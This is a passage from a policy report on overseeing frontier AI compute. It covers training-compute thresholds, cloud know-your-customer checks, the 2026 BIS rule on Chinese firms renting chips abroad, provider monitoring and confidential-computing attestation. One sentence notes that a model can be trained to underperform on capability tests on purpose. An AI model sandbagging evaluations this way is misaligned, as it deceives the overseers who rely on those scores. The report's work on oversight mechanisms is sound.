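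A developer can also count training operations from the model's design. For each token, or fragment of text, the model makes a forward pass to produce a prediction, which takes about two operations per active weight, and a backward pass to work out the correction, which takes about four. Training therefore takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of active weights and *D* the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

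Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates and investigate large differences. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds. A mismatch could expose a careless or clumsy report, but the developer supplies both numbers, and according to Ansari, neither the EU, the United States nor Britain has established an independent technical way to check them. Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. That test would flag genuine improvements in algorithms as well as false reports, so regulators would have to investigate further to tell which they had found.

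### Objections to a compute threshold

As researchers find better algorithms, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold misses models as capable as those it once caught. Heim and colleagues reply that if extra compute continues to improve models, the most capable ones will still come from the few companies that spend the most. That answers the objection if the aim is to give governments an early look at new abilities, but not if the aim is to catch every model that could, say, help someone make a weapon. Erben and colleagues would leave later models that fall below the threshold to other rules, including the Commission's power to designate them. Lowering the threshold instead would also cover many older models that pose little risk.

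A threshold also misses dangerous specialised models. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, though it was trained with fewer than 10²³ operations. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models of the same size, and Heim and colleagues accept that compute is the wrong tool for this kind of risk.

Developers and users can improve a model after its main training run, often with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of the Allen Institute for AI, which adjusted its 405-billion-weight Tülu model to prefer the kinds of answer that a grader had rated useful. This step took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original training, and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is modest, but Erben and colleagues accept that similarly small amounts of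 compute can sharply improve particular abilities.

Lawmakers have responded by adding later training to the total. The FRONTIER Act would include a developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Both rules would catch a second large training run but not the Tülu step.

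Counting training operations misses gains in capability that involve no training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite Big Sleep, a system Google built by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger, which found a previously unknown software flaw. They also expect gains when governments combine models with classified data or specialised equipment that the developer never had. They propose keeping the rules for models and adding rules for the companies, the finished systems and the cloud services. Most of these researchers work for Google DeepMind, which is subject to the model rules, but they do not ask for those rules to be relaxed.

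The FRONTIER Act moves partway towards regulating companies rather than individual models. Its heavier duties would fall on developers with large revenues that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and the heaviest on those that had spent $10 billion. But the Act would cover a company only if it had trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so a firm that built powerful products on other companies' models would not be covered, however much it spent.

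A harder objection to answer is that extra computation during inference can make up for less training. A model that produces a longer chain of reasoning, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt, can match a larger model that answers at once. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a model trained with 10²⁴ operations makes up for a hundredfold shortfall in training this way. The EU rules, the British rules and the revoked US order contain nothing about inference.

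Erben and colleagues reply that the extra inference happens when customers use a model, so it falls outside a rule about how developers train one. They would count heavy inference that a developer uses to produce the training signal. For example, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, the search for each move took about 540 times as many operations as the training update that followed. The reply fairly describes the purpose of a training threshold, but it does not address the risk from inference during use. Ansari concludes that thresholds are useful for a first screening but are not enough on their own. A cluster register might capture some of the heaviest inference, since serving a model at scale takes many accelerators, but a cluster's size does not show what it is computing.

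Finally, a developer that spreads a run over several sites or providers may stay below the threshold if each operator counts only the compute in its own records, so the total has to be tracked by developer and model across all of them.

### Choices for whoever sets the line

The choice of what a threshold applies to largely decides who must count the compute. A threshold on training runs follows the model, which is what might cause harm. But only the developer can reliably report a run's total, because a provider bills for chip-hours and may not know which of them belong to one run. The developer also needs a definition of "run". Erben and colleagues would leave out compute used for abandoned experiments and for generating data that the developer could reuse for other models, even though the EU Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the methods that improve a model and should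 count.

A threshold per customer is easier for providers to apply because they already keep billing records and can add up each tenant's chip-hours. It would also cover tenants that use as much compute for inference or weather forecasting as others use for training. It would miss Google and Meta almost entirely when they use their own machines, because they aren't renting from a provider. Customer rules suit cases where the concern is who rents the compute, as with the interim US rule of November 2026 on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips abroad.

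Thresholds can also apply to a site or to a company. A site has an address, a power supply and an operator, so a duty to register it is fairly easy to enforce, but the law has to say who registers. At the Texas site that Anthropic uses through Lambda, a register of only owners or operators would omit Anthropic, even though its model is on the machines. A threshold based on a company's total compute would include Anthropic and cover all its suppliers, but the overseer would need to know which subsidiaries and affiliates to combine. The FRONTIER Act combines them for revenue and spending, but not for compute.

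The threshold depends on how many models the overseer can examine properly. In March 2024, Heim and colleagues counted three or four existing systems above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A year later, Erben and colleagues projected the number for dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. They recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶ and focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even 10²⁶ is now well below the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times that much compute, and the outside estimate for the largest models of 2026 is 13 times.

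Lawmakers could base the threshold on spending or test scores instead of operations. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, but a spending threshold would need adjusting every year as chips became cheaper, and accountants could disagree about whether to include salaries and failed experiments. Test scores measure ability directly, but they are available only once the model exists, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose.

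Frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to cover the same number of leading models would have to double about every six months and rise 16- to 25-fold over two years. Erben and colleagues suggest reviews twice a year. A formula could update the threshold automatically, for example by keeping it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, but developers could not plan around it, and a leading company could change the threshold for everyone by choosing what to disclose.

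Laws and bills differ in who can change the compute threshold and how. The European Commission can do it through secondary legislation, without a full vote of Parliament. An American bill of 2025 with a 10²⁶ threshold would have let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition but left the decision to Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce official would review the threshold at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, with at least 180 days' notice.

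Under the bill, the official who adjusts the compute threshold could raise it but not lower it. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, yet those improvements are the main reason a lower threshold might be needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel adjust the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute, which would usually mean lowering it. Raising the threshold is enough for an overseer that only wants to monitor the most advanced models, but one that wants to stop a particular ability from spreading needs to be able to lower it.

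## How to check who is renting

A provider that adds up a tenant's chip-hours still needs to know who the tenant is. The name on the account may belong to a reseller, a subsidiary or a shell company, and the provider has little commercial reason to investigate if the customer pays on time. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the provider confirms a customer's identity, finds out who owns it and asks what it wants the compute for. Banks have long run such checks to catch money laundering, while cloud companies have mostly required only a working payment method.

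### A proposal that stalled

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks on customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. Officials would adjust the threshold as the technology changed, to avoid burdening everyone else. Egan and Heim thought this would be more precise than controlling chip sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and suspend access at any time. They also wanted other countries to adopt similar checks, since customers could otherwise avoid them by renting elsewhere.

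In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure and for their foreign resellers. The proposal relied on a 2021 presidential order about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and the 2023 presidential order on AI.

A provider would have had to establish which of its customers were foreign. For each one, it would have had to collect and verify a name, an address, payment and contact details, and the IP addresses the customer used. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, meaning the people who held at least a quarter of it or substantially controlled it. The provider would have had to certify its procedures to the department every year.

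The proposal would also have required providers to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious hacking. The department could have ordered providers to refuse or restrict accounts from particular countries or people.

Commerce took comments until April 2024 but issued no final rule before President Biden left office. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, found that the government had taken few steps to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in the United States or abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the government needed a know-your-customer scheme even if it never meant to block anyone, because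 without one it could not tell how much compute China was using.

### Renting chips they could not buy

American export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country. When a company sells computing capacity, the chips stay where they are and the customer receives only results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that such a company was not exporting any of the three, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

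In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips exported anywhere in the world "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the text did not expressly cover a data centre that bought chips and rented them to Chinese customers. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips still appeared able to rent them in Malaysia.

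The Biden administration tried to limit the number of chips abroad in January 2025 with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have capped most countries' imports between 2025 and 2027 at a total processing performance (TPP, BIS's measure of a chip's power) of 790 million each, or roughly 50,000 H100s according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A country that aligned its controls with American ones could double the cap, and cloud companies vetted by the US government could build outside it. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

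BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and did not replace it for 18 months. During that time it could have attached conditions about renting to its export licences, but, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it had not historically used that power. BIS made an exception in January 2026, when it began to consider licences for some advanced chips going to China. The Federal Register (2026) notice required the Chinese buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users and the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other places. A supplier shipping the same chips to a cloud company in Malaysia did not have to file such a list.

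### How much Chinese companies rent

Cloud providers rarely disclose their customers, and Chinese companies say little about what they rent. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, nevertheless estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity abroad would make up about 24% of China's total compute by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). About three-quarters of the foreign sites were in Southeast Asia.

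ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* puts China's rented compute at about 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 2.8 million of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. On those figures, renting adds about 28% to the compute that China has at home, and would add about 47% a year later. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that even a modest share of American cloud compute could already be raising China's total by more than 60%. That figure is an estimate of what the market could supply, not of what Chinese companies are known to have rented. The gap between the two estimates suggests how little anyone can confirm.

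Individual deals are easier to document. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their newest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through foreign clouds. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years. Carnegie suspects that Chinese companies also rent inside the United States but prefer other countries, because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

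The French bank Natixis estimated that 32% of the data-centre capacity operating in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had Chinese owners or tenants, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026). The share would be 63% if every tenant that Natixis could not identify was Chinese. These figures cover all kinds of data centres, so they are not direct estimates of the share of AI chips, but the gap between them shows how much capacity has tenants that an outsider cannot identify.

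### Nvidia's 51% condition

Nvidia acted before the US government did. In early November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that Nvidia had given the instruction verbally since the summer and applied it only to future contracts. One provider complained that the requirement would "definitely hurt business". Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*.

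An operator can meet this condition only if it knows which of its customers are Chinese, so Nvidia was in effect requiring a KYC check. But the condition limits Chinese customers' share of sales, not the amount of compute they can rent. An operator with 100,000 H100s could still rent 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, which is more than enough to train a model past 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

### What a chip seller must find out

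BIS announced its own rule on 15 November 2026 and put it into force on 19 November. According to the announcement (BIS, 2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Unusually, the announcement also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), so an "SI model" in its text is an AI model.

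Under the new § 744.24 of the export regulations, a chip seller, whether a chipmaker, server manufacturer or reseller, needs a BIS licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company is therefore covered.

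Under export law, a seller that is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, so it cannot protect itself by not asking. To show that it lacked knowledge, the seller must obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether anyone in Macau or the embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers.

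If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the seller must treat this as a red flag. BIS then presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is the rule's main safeguard against sales that go ahead with questions unanswered, as can happen with an ordinary KYC check.

The words "to or for" extend the checks further. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, according to BIS, a licence is also needed if a data centre's non-Chinese customer trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. An operator therefore needs to know what some of its customers are doing and for whom, which it cannot learn from a company register.

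### The line of 12 million TPP

BIS calculates TPP by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 at 16-bit precision has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the limit of 12 million. Newer Nvidia chips cross it in smaller numbers, with 334 B200s or four racks of 72 of the later B300s. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan come to 540 million TPP, 45 times the limit.

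This threshold is low compared with those in the laws on training. At the 35% utilisation used earlier for training runs, 760 H100s perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. They would take about 14 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about 12 years to reach 10²⁶. BIS's guidance of May 2025 suggested extra scrutiny for data centres above 10 megawatts, and 760 H100s need roughly one megawatt. The Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much computing power in a year without a licence.

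Because the rule covers running models as well as training them, its threshold does not need to be as high as the compute used in a frontier training run. A low threshold is also harder to stay under by splitting an order into small pieces. BIS counts the compute at one data centre or across "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads as a single system and need only a digital link. A large cloud company that balances work among its sites could therefore have to add up covered customers' compute across much of its network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises such companies to work out which of their sites count together and consider separating the machines that serve covered customers.

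However, the count is per data centre, not per customer. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of 50 unconnected providers, 35,000 in all, and every provider would stay under the threshold if none had other covered customers. The company could not efficiently combine the chips into one training run, but it could use them to run trained models or many small experiments.

### What a data centre must do

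A data centre operator also has legal duties, even if it did not import the chips. BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer of the hardware, so an operator that takes on covered customers above the threshold after delivery needs its own licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement and tell it to follow BIS's KYC guidance.

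Operators already serving covered companies above the line have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Under the rule, those that don't will "face future export restrictions". This threat may matter most to operators that want to keep buying American chips. The penalty is less clear for those content with the machines they have. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

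BIS makes no exception for foreign data centres that American companies run. But § 744.24 does not cover sites inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company could rent the same B200s in Virginia without triggering it. The 2024 proposal for American cloud providers would have addressed that case.

### Exceptions and added licences

A seller needs no licence under § 744.24 if the data centre gives covered companies access only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, provided it reports the arrangement to BIS. The systems must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose and cannot generate new content. The exception could matter to ByteDance, whose video feeds depend on recommendations, but the same chips can train a language model. A provider that relies on the exception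 therefore has to trust its customer's description or find a way to check the work.

BIS also now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it sees a high risk that they will end up elsewhere. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports listing the parties and their parents, the destination, and the model and number of chips. According to Holland & Knight, shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only preapproved entities.

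BIS can extend the requirements by notifying a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence. This lets officials act on intelligence that the seller could not have found itself.

The same rule formally abolished the Diffusion Rule, including its country caps and its control on model weights. BIS now looks mainly at who will use the chips and at each shipment to countries it considers risky.

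### One customer with a hidden parent

Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 B200s from a Japanese data centre to train a language model. An offshore holding company owns the tenant, and a technology company in Shenzhen owns the holding company. The order comes to 36 million TPP, three times the threshold. The data centre operator has to buy the chips before it can rent them out.

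The tenant passes a simple identity check because it has a Singapore registration number, address and bank account. The operator must then ask who owns the tenant. The tenant's shareholder register lists the holding company, but the tenant declines to say who owns that company.

Before shipping, the server manufacturer asks the operator for its KYC information. The operator replies that it does not know the tenant's ultimate owner. That is a red flag, so the manufacturer has to stop and obtain the missing documents, persuade the operator to drop the tenant, or apply for a licence. If the documents show that the owner is in Shenzhen, the manufacturer needs the licence. Up to this point the checks have worked without either company having to identify the owner, because not knowing who it was is enough to require the manufacturer to stop.

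A tenant that lies is harder to catch. It could name a Singaporean friend as the holding company's owner and supply matching documents, and the operator and manufacturer might both approve the order in good faith. Clues may appear later, such as payments from China or staff who always log in from Shenzhen. The manufacturer will probably never see them, since it has already shipped the chips. The operator might, but once it knows the truth it cannot lawfully carry on without a licence, so an operator that has borrowed heavily to buy the chips has a strong reason not to look.

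The Shenzhen parent could also restructure openly, by selling most of its shares to friendly investors while still choosing the directors. The checks cover control as well as ownership, and BIS says it wrote them partly with spin-offs in mind. But proving control is much harder than reading a share register, because control may depend on private agreements or on who the directors listen to.

If the data centre were in Malaysia and had no American parent, its supplier would need a licence for the chips whoever the tenants were, and BIS could examine the deal before any chips shipped. In Japan, BIS relies on the companies to notice problems with the tenants.

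### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports and re-exports of items, and over their transfer within a foreign country. BIS reasons that it is still regulating items, because a data centre that takes on a Chinese tenant changes the end use of its chips, and BIS's regulations already treat a change of end use abroad as a transfer. Critics can reply, as BIS itself held in 2009 and 2014, that the tenant receives a service while the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner.

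The Remote Access Security Act would have settled the matter by giving BIS express power to restrict remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Asia Times, 2026), but it has not become law and, like the FRONTIER Act, will lapse in January 2027. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. BIS then claimed much of the same power without the bill. It also cited the 2018 act to skip the usual period of public comment before a rule takes effect, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule is already in force.

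The rule's requirement that foreign operators get permission to continue a service is more open to challenge than its requirement that sellers ask about tenants. BIS has long set conditions on who may receive American chips and for what purpose, and the Carnegie Endowment accepted months earlier that BIS could use licence conditions to restrict renting. The seller's duty extends that power. Requiring a foreign operator to get permission when it imported its chips lawfully is a larger step. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, an earlier analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered a data centre in China and concluded that BIS could restrict its cloud services only if "U.S. persons" took part in the sale.

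### Deals made before November 2026

In the rule's introduction, BIS also argues that the October 2023 requirement on chips exported "for an entity" in China had always covered a data centre whose main remote user was Chinese. It defines a main user as one that takes more than half of the total compute. It advises companies that broke the requirement under this reading to report themselves.

The half-share test and the 12-million line therefore cover different deals. If a Chinese company rents 11,000 of the 20,000 B200s in a Malaysian data centre, BIS may regard the original export as a violation from the date of delivery. If it rents 9,000, the export passes the half-share test, but the operator needs a licence to continue. A data centre that meets Nvidia's 51% condition also happens to pass the older half-share test.

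BIS can point to its guidance of 31 May 2026, which stated that the licence requirement for chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied. But BIS (2026) also said there that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop their existing operations. Together with the older opinions on computing services, this gives a company a reasonable case that it believed its rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deals "contestable", and in May the Carnegie Endowment described the rental arrangements as neither clandestine nor illicit.

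An operator with a large Chinese tenant can either report itself, admitting to a violation that a court might not recognise, or stay silent and risk losing access to future chips if BIS's reading prevails.

### What the checks cost providers

The direct burden is paperwork. Sellers must collect records on people they have never dealt with, operators must trace their tenants' owners, and both must repeat the work as tenants and owners change. Large cloud companies already have compliance departments, but a small operator may have to build one or turn customers away. American companies operating in Southeast Asia also avoid the new country licences, which gives them an advantage over local rivals.

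Losing tenants could cost much more. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre that serves Chinese companies. Natixis estimated that Malaysia and Thailand each have more than 45% of their capacity linked to China, against about 15% in Singapore. It also cited a cost model where an operator that borrows most of the money for a B200 cluster has to rent it out about 80% of the time to cover its monthly costs. A few months' wait for a licence, or the loss of one large Chinese tenant, could make such an operator lose money. Banks have lent $48 billion to Southeast Asian data centres through syndicated loans since 2023, and Natixis reported that some lenders had become more cautious.

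In its statement on the 51% report, Nvidia objected on strategic grounds, arguing that if the world's clouds use foreign chips, other countries will also build the models and applications that run on them. How soon that could happen depends on the supply of alternative chips. According to ServerNews, Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to total less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia ships that year. In the short term, most Chinese companies that lose rented Nvidia chips will not find enough Chinese chips to replace them. The rule is meant to cause this shortage, which is also why those companies will try hard to get around the rule.

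## What a cloud provider can see of its customers' work

After a provider has checked who a tenant is, it may still need to know what the tenant is doing. The recommender exception in the BIS rule, for instance, depends on the difference between a video feed and a language model. The provider knows a good deal without opening any files, because it keeps records for billing, maintenance and fraud detection.

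### What the records show

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and interviews with providers to work out what data providers collect. Account records, much of which a customer can fake, hold names, addresses, card or bank details and tax numbers, along with users' IP addresses, login times and device settings.

Billing records are hard for a customer to fake because the provider sets up the machines and knows which chips the customer reserved, for how long and how they are networked. The provider also meters the data entering and leaving the cluster, the traffic between servers and the power they draw. It can use these measurements to make a rough guess at the kind of work being done. A large training run, for example, keeps thousands of chips steadily busy and exchanging data with each other, while sending little data outside the cluster.

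Some providers also collect readings from inside each server, such as how busy each GPU is, but whether they can depends on who runs the operating system. Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a monitoring program, publishes each GPU's model, unique ID, utilisation, memory use, power draw and errors. Researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers exposing these readings to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The cloud company Voltage Park confirmed that the exposed copies on its machines had all been installed by customers. A provider that rents out whole servers may therefore have no such readings unless the tenant shares them, though it can still get data from its power meters and network switches.

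From billing records alone, a provider can sometimes tell whether a tenant rented enough computing power to train a model above a regulatory threshold. Suppose a tenant reserves 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. At 35% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that is about 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, well over the EU threshold if the tenant used it all on one model. Even at 60% utilisation, with all the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be about 9.2 × 10²⁵, just short of the American threshold. But the bill would look the same if the tenant had trained fifty small models or answered customers' questions for 90 days.

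### What the provider could read

The supplier of a hosted model handles every request and reply. Goemans and colleagues describe how it could limit its use of this access with an automatic filter that keeps logs for inspection only when it detects a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen.

A company that rents out machines has to look deliberately to see what its customers are doing on them. Encryption protects files on disk and data on the network, but an ordinary processor can compute only on unencrypted data. Asad and Grunseid (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that prompts, replies and model weights are all readable in the host's memory during inference. Anyone who controls the hypervisor or can physically reach the machine could copy them.

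Contracts are the main restraint on providers looking at customers' data. According to Heim and colleagues, providers' terms generally prohibit this without permission, except to keep the cluster working or to obey the law. Providers typically also audit their employees' access. European data-protection law limits what a provider may do with personal data but sets fewer limits on data about companies, which is most of what a frontier training run generates. The law sometimes requires providers to look, for example to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

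Tenants usually have no way of checking that the provider keeps its promise.

### Four jobs for providers

Heim and colleagues propose that governments give cloud companies four roles, much as banks and airlines already keep records, check identities and turn people away on the state's behalf.

| Role | What the provider would do | Position today |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect weights, code and data against theft | Providers do this commercially; Heim and colleagues thought it enough against opportunists but not against state-backed hackers |
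| Record keeper | Keep identity and usage records that officials can request | Providers keep most of them for their own purposes |
| Verifier | Check who the customer is and whether the work matches what it declared | Ownership checks are spreading because of the BIS rule; checks on the work are mostly a proposal |
| Enforcer | Limit or end access for customers that break the rules | Routine for whole accounts; stopping one particular model would require a view of the customer's code or data |

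A customer wanting a cluster large enough for frontier training would declare what it planned to run. The provider would compare the declaration with its own measurements, ask about any mismatch, and report to officials if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. It could also withhold the chips until the customer proved it had notified the government of a large run.

American providers have no general duty to report training runs, now that the Biden order has been revoked and the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal has stalled. The EU requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each site's energy use and data traffic, but these reports don't cover individual customers.

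A provider also has reasons to be a lenient verifier. It earns money from the customer and may own part of it, as Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes, spot checks on the providers themselves and possibly licences, so an overseer that relied on providers would still need its own inspectors.

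### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing changes what the provider can read. On an Intel server with Nvidia GPUs, it works in five steps.

1. The provider starts a virtual machine in the processor's protected mode. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds.
2. The processor takes a measurement, a kind of digital fingerprint, of the software it loads, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
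3. The GPU starts in its own protected mode and signs a report on its identity, firmware and settings.
4. The tenant checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. This is attestation. The GPU releases the keys for the session only if the checks succeed.
5. The tenant sends in its data and weights. The hardware encrypts whatever passes between processor and GPU, or from one GPU to another in the same server.

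According to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), the GPU uses access controls to keep the host out of its memory, without encrypting every byte.

The provider keeps its account and billing records and can still measure traffic and power. Asad and Grunseid found that protected mode left the GPUs' energy use unchanged or slightly lower, so a power meter would remain a fair guide to how hard the chips were working. But Nvidia disables detailed tracing of GPU programs in protected mode to stop data leaking through the trace, so an overseer could not get such a trace from a tenant.

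The provider still starts the machines and assigns the GPUs. On servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, the provider's software also programs the switches that connect the GPUs. Yin and Wang found that a tenant cannot get a signed record of that software or of the routes it sets. A tenant with several GPUs therefore has to trust the provider to set the switches correctly, while a tenant with a single GPU does not depend on them.

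### Proving one fact about a model

Attestation can also let a developer convince an outsider, such as a regulator, of its model's score on a safety test without handing over the model. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built a system that could do this on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100.

The request names the task and includes a fresh random number, so nobody can reuse an old answer. Software inside the protected machine loads the model and the test, takes a fingerprint of each, runs the test and fingerprints the result. The hardware signs all of this together with the GPU's report. The regulator checks the signatures with the help of Intel and Nvidia, and learns that a model with this fingerprint got this result on this test, without ever seeing the weights.

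Training data is harder to protect from tampering, because a large dataset does not fit in protected memory and the training program picks records at random. A dishonest host could swap records on the disk. Chantasantitam and colleagues fingerprint each record as the program reads it, then combine the fingerprints with a method that gives the same result in any order. Their system added less than 11% to the running time of common tasks. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses attestation for a narrower claim, that a safety filter on an AI agent ran.

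Such proofs have two weaknesses that better engineering would not remove. The regulator needs someone it trusts to confirm what a fingerprint represents, such as a dataset without virus sequences. A proof also covers only the run the developer submitted, so it cannot rule out that the developer trained another copy elsewhere with the omitted data.

Tenants can already rent protected virtual machines with H100s from Google Cloud, for example, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Customers of hosted models have fewer options. Ansari notes that Google's Vertex AI service, which serves Gemini and other companies' models, does not offer attested inference, so a customer has no hardware-signed proof of which model produced an answer. Ansari thinks companies could meet a legal requirement for attested inference within two or three years by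 adapting what they already have. Cryptographic proof of training is much further off, and Ansari puts it among the least mature of the 20 oversight mechanisms compared in the earlier study.

### Costs and weaknesses

Asad and Grunseid measured how much speed Nvidia's B200 loses in protected mode. When serving a model, it lost about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with some standard setups. Yin and Wang found losses of 13–27% on the newer B300 with default settings. Both pairs work for companies that sell confidential computing, but their explanations agree. The GPU calculates at almost full speed, and the delay comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU, where each transfer has to be encrypted and wait its turn.

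Software changes can avoid much of this loss. Changing one setting recovered 57% of it in one of Yin and Wang's tests, and a redesigned loader cut the time to load OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. But faster chips make the problem worse, because they speed up the calculations but not the transfers.

The loss is larger for training. Asad and Grunseid measured 10–13% on eight GPUs in one server, all of it from encrypting the traffic between the GPUs. They did not test traffic between servers, which frontier training depends on. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 80 million H100-hours, so the same loss would add another 8 to 10 million. Few developers would pay for that just to satisfy a regulator, though some might to protect their weights.

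The protection must also hold against the provider, which controls the building and the server's firmware. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) described TEE.fail, an attack that defeats Nvidia's, AMD's and Intel's protections with a small device fitted beneath a memory chip. The attack takes about three minutes, but the attacker must also have compromised the operating system kernel.

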